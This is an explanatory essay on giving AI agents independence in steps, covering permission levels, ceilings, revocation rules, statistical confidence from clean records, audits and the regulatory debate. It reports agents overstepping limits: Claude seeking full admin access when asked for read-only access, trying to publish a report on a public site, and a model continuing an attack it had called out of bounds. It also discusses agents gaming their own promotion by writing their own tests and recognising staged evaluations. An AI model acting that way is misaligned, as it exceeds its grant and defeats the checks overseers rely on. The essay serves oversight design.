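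In some fields an automatic check can partly replace expertise. A proof checker, for example, verifies each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Someone who can't follow the proof can still rely on the result if she understands the statement well enough to know that the agent proved what she wanted.

Most work has no such checker, and even experts may lack what they need to verify it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research, most of it computational. Of these, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new.

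Eisele recommends learning alongside the agent to stay able to question its work. This takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and nobody can do it for every subject. An operator who can't learn the subject could pay an expert for a few hours instead. The expert would probably help her more by staging several cases in which good and bad judgement lead to different actions than by reading another hundred results from familiar work.

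## Granting an agent more independence in steps

Stepwise autonomy is one way for an operator to decide what to let an agent do, given the evidence she has gathered about it. She widens the agent's permissions for one kind of action at a time, sets the condition for each step before she sees the results, and decides in advance what will make her take the permission back. She could instead form one opinion of the agent and relax her supervision of everything as that opinion improves.

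A developer's rules might look like this:

| Kind of action | At first | Condition for the next step | Next step | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | She reviews every test | The first 60 have no faults | She reviews a random tenth | A fault in the sample, or a new model |
| Migrating a copy of the database | She approves the plan and checks the result | The first 100 lose no data | She only checks the result | Any lost data, or a new model |
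| Deleting live data | She approves each deletion | None | No change | Does not apply |

However well the agent writes tests, it gains no freedom to delete live data.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have used scales to grade automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely controlled undersea vehicles.

 

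In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by what is left for the user to do. They illustrate all five with the same agent and request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises on request |
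| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

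(Feng and colleagues use "operator" only for the first role. The person who sets an agent to work can have any of the five.)

An agent's autonomy can be treated as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can still ask before every action, and a weaker one can work alone on a simple, narrow task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same distinction for organisations. Its five levels depend on how much accountability an organisation will accept for an agent, and it predicts that most applications will stay within the lowest three.

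Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that would set the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given environment. This could be a useful upper limit, but an operator who gave her agent one level for everything would ignore differences between its skills. The five roles are more useful to her if she chooses one for each kind of action. She might be an observer for tests, a consultant for a redesign and an approver for anything that touches live data. Osmani (2026) gives software engineers similar advice in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. He asks what level each task deserves and what verification would justify it, and expects an engineer to move between levels several times a day.

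The kinds of action an agent may take without approval have to be narrow enough to limit what it can do. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice allows almost anything. Users who write such a rule may not realize that it also lets the agent run a script that deletes the database.

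### A ceiling and a way back

If good results always expand an agent's permissions, a long enough run of them will eventually let it do anything. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a fixed ceiling to prevent this. When granting permission, the user decides which effects the agent may ever have under that grant. Below the ceiling, the system can reduce the agent's authority at any time and increase it when the evidence meets a stated condition. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.

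One reason for the ceiling is that the agent often produces the evidence used to judge it. If it earns more authority when its tests pass, and it also writes the tests, it has some control over its own promotion. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects stay below the ceiling if an outside monitor checks every relevant action, judges correctly what each action could do, and is beyond the agent's control. They don't prove that the actions below the ceiling are good.

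Their second safeguard is a list of changes that leave the grant in force. Any other change suspends it before the agent's next protected action, even if that action is below the ceiling. Such a change may be a new model, a new tool, a sub-agent or a new phase of the work. A new phase matters because an agent that moves from testing code to releasing it can do more damage, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

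Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most manual approvals, has simple versions of both safeguards. The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside site, so a user who wants to take one of them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

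*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted, although most of the commercial agents it examined did. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends revoking permissions automatically and allowing standing permissions only for routine tasks that are easy to reverse.

### Why the condition comes first

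An operator can promote almost any agent if she sets the condition for promotion after seeing the results, or keeps restarting the count. Suppose she requires 60 clean tasks. An agent that fails 5% of the time has only about a 5% chance of completing its first 60 tasks without a failure. But if she restarts the count after each failure, the same agent will reach 60 in a row after about 414 tasks on average, including about 20 failures.

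An operator deciding whether to give an agent more independence can count every task it has done, including the failures before its latest clean run. If the agent fails early, she could require a longer record or a low failure rate over all its tasks. She may discard the earlier failures if something relevant has changed, but then she should discard the earlier successes too.

Some mediocre agents also meet the condition. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks has a 55% chance of completing its first 60 without a failure. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm its mistakes would do.

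### Expected loss

After an agent completes 600 tasks without a failure, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.5%. If the rate were 0.5% and each failure lost $100, the operator should expect one failure in the next 200 tasks, for a loss of $100. At the same rate, a single irreversible action that would lose $50,000 if it were wrong has an expected loss of $250.

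If each approval takes $5 of her time, approving all 200 small tasks would cost $1,000 and prevent an expected loss of at most $100 at the bound. Approving the irreversible action would cost $5 and could prevent an expected loss of $250.

Her approval is worth the $5 if she would catch more than 2% of the mistakes. The testers who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands would have saved $34 on average, and even the 5% who refused late in a session would correspond to a saving of $12.50. Those commands were clearly dangerous, though, and she might catch fewer mistakes that are hard to see.

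She can use the same arithmetic to work out how long a record she needs before she stops checking. If her checks caught every mistake, a $5 check on a $100 mistake would be worthwhile only while the failure rate was above 5%, and about 60 clean tasks are enough evidence that the rate is lower. For the $50,000 mistake, the break-even rate is 1 in 10,000, so she would need about 30,000 clean actions.

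If the 600 tasks were all software tests, the bound doesn't apply to a deletion, and $250 may be far too low. The bound is also cautious, since a uniform prior would give an expected failure rate of about 0.17%, a third of the bound. Expected loss is a poor guide to a mistake that would close the business, because the operator can't average the loss over many tries.

### Confidence bootstrapping

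An operator who can't accept even one mistake of a certain kind needs to know how much longer the agent can probably work without making it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate this for autonomous vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Some initial confidence justifies a small amount of operation. If that goes well, it justifies a further limited amount, and so on, in a process they call confidence bootstrapping. The confidence horizon is the amount of further operation for which the chance of avoiding any mishap stays above a chosen level.

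The assessor starts with a probability *P* that the system has no fault that could cause the mishap. If it does have one, it fails at some unknown rate *q*. After *n* clean tasks, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is:

[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

The method uses the value of *q* that makes this chance smallest. A system with a high failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a tiny rate will probably complete the next *m* tasks without failing too, so the worst case is a rate between the two.

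Here is what 600 clean tasks justify if the operator wants a 95% chance of no mishap:

| Confidence beforehand that the agent can never make this mistake | Further tasks justified |
|---|---|
| 50% | 120 |
| 72% | 300 |
| 82% | 600 |
| 92% | 3,000 |

An operator who started with a uniform prior would put the chance of another 600 clean tasks at only 50%. The difference comes from the possibility that the agent has no such fault, which the uniform prior effectively rules out. But the method requires some initial confidence, and to justify 60,000 further tasks, an operator would have to be almost 95% sure before the first task that the agent had no such fault.

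Risk also adds up over repeated steps. If an operator starts at 82% and doubles the record at each step, it grows from 600 tasks to 1,200, then 2,400, then 4,800. Each step has at most a 5% chance of a mishap if the earlier ones were clean, but the chance of at least one mishap across the three steps could be as high as 12%.

The confidence horizon is measured in tasks, so an operator who runs ten agents instead of one will reach it ten times as fast. Bishop and colleagues describe a fleet of five vehicles that has operated safely for two years. If the company then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months, but if it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never drops below about 15 months. An operator could likewise add agents gradually, to leave time to learn from each stage before the next.

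Bishop and colleagues think the method best suits simple systems in controlled settings. It requires that neither the system nor its use changes, unless there is good evidence that a change has made things no worse. A single mishap destroys the confidence built up so far. Nobody could plausibly be 82% sure that a general-purpose agent will never make any mistake. An operator might be that sure that it will never cause one particular harm, such as deleting live data, if a separate, well-tested block is in place to prevent it.

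### Keeping trust calibrated afterwards

After the operator gives an agent more freedom, she sees less of its work, but random audits give her a fair sample. Suppose the agent does 100 tasks a day and she audits ten of them, catching 80% of the failures she looks at. If an update raises the failure rate to 5%, she will find the first failure after about 25 audits on average, or two and a half days. The agent will have failed about 12 times by then. But if it makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, she would need 1,250 working days on average to find one at the same audit rate.

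The statistical case for random audits is good, but it assumes that the auditor pays attention. Auditors may miss errors, just as the programmers who reviewed finished code missed most of the defects planted in it. There is no direct evidence that regular audits keep operators' trust accurate over months.

Staged cases can reveal rare mistakes much sooner, but an agent may recognise that they are staged. They can also keep the operator alert, although in the laboratory they mostly helped with failures of the same kind as those staged, and only over a few hours. Short periods of manual work helped in flight simulator experiments, but the participants were not supervising AI agents.

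Demotion means returning the agent to closer supervision after a failure or a relevant change. A demotion rule fixed in advance takes effect at once, whereas an operator may keep trusting the agent through several failures. Feng and colleagues would require a developer to renew an agent's certificate when its model, tools or environment changes, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that current evidence and conditions should continue to justify an agent's authority.

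The case for demoting an agent after a failure rests mainly on reliability calculations and security design, rather than on studies of operators who do it. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks may be excellent for low-stakes work, but a rule that demotes it after every failure would repeatedly take away its independence. The operator can limit this problem by demoting the agent only for the kinds of action that the failure bears on, and by keeping it in supervised work, where it can build a new record.

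### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also limit its own independence by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic compared these stops with users' interruptions in half a million Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it, and the gap grew as tasks became more complex.

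Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to clarify a vague request in 13%. In another 12%, it asked for passwords or access and may have had no way to continue without them. It asked for approval before an action in only 11% of cases.

These figures suggest that Claude has some sense of when a task is uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that they don't show whether it stopped at the right moments. Some of the questions may have been unnecessary or prompted by the product's planning feature. To find out, researchers would need to judge a sample of tasks independently and count the needless questions and the times Claude should have asked but didn't.

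In one case from Anthropic's account of auto mode, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked both attempts. When an agent doesn't realise it is about to do something wrong, as in these cases, it has no reason to ask, so its questions can't replace an outside check.

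An agent that usually asks questions when it should could make its operator less careful. She may come to treat its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, much as students relied on a diagnostic aid until it missed a fault. An operator who wants to rely on her agent's questions should stage a few cases where it ought to ask and check whether it does.

### The comparison with medical training

Medicine has a well-developed system for granting trainees independence in steps. In 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors entrust trainees with particular professional activities, such as a procedure or the care of a certain kind of patient. A trainee first observes, then acts with a supervisor in the room, then with one who can come quickly, then without supervision, and finally supervises others. A trainee can be at different stages for different activities.

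This supports granting permission by task, and treating it as a decision that someone makes and can reverse. But a trainee who can do a procedure safely on Friday can almost certainly do it on Monday, while a vendor may have replaced an agent's model over the weekend. A trainee's supervisor has also usually done the procedure many times, while an agent's operator may not know how to do the work at all.

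Supervisors also judge whether trainees know their limits and will call for help. They have long experience of how people behave, and a trainee's answer about what they would do probably predicts their behavior better than an agent's does. Mythos 5, for example, said that an attack would be out of bounds and then continued one. A misjudged trainee can harm only their own patients, but a faulty model can make the same mistake for many thousands of users in a day.

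Operators have an advantage over medical supervisors because they can run copies of an agent through hundreds of staged cases in an afternoon without putting a patient at risk.

The last stage, supervising others, needs particular care when the supervisor is an agent. Osmani describes manager agents that delegate work, check the results and bring only the remaining decisions to a person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent may be good at a task without knowing enough to judge whether other agents can be trusted with it. An operator should therefore treat supervision as a separate kind of action, with its own record.

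### The dispute over rules

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that regulators should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes. It expected such a requirement to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

Anthropic's later results support part of this argument. In one study, testers refused few dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are not rates for ordinary use, and people who chose different modes may have been doing different work.

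Willison agrees that constant approval doesn't make people safe. But he notes that the classifier also missed some dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This is consistent with weighing the time approval takes against the expected loss, which justifies approval for a rare, irreversible change but not for small tasks that can be undone.

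The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to human oversight. High-risk systems must be designed so that people can understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The Act does not generally require people to approve each action. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, they now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered, so the duties probably would not apply to an ordinary coding agent.

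Microsoft is setting rules for its models' own conduct. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page draft, published in September, that is meant to keep people in meaningful control and to guide the company's models from 2027. THE Journal reported that month that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. That requirement addresses agents that look for another route after a refusal. But the rules only describe what Microsoft wants, and operators will still need evidence that the models follow them.

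In 2025, Mitchell and a different group of co-authors argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk increases with autonomy. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of their fifth level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors can build up when nobody intervenes. They suggest two possible exceptions: agents in a closed environment, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, and work so complex that human intervention makes the results worse.

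The first exception is easier to defend, because it limits the harm whatever the agent does. The second requires evidence that people's interventions do more damage than the mistakes they prevent, including the rare and serious ones, which are the hardest to measure. Even if that evidence existed for one kind of work, it would justify leaving the agent alone only there. The operator could still limit what the agent may do and keep the power to revoke its permissions.
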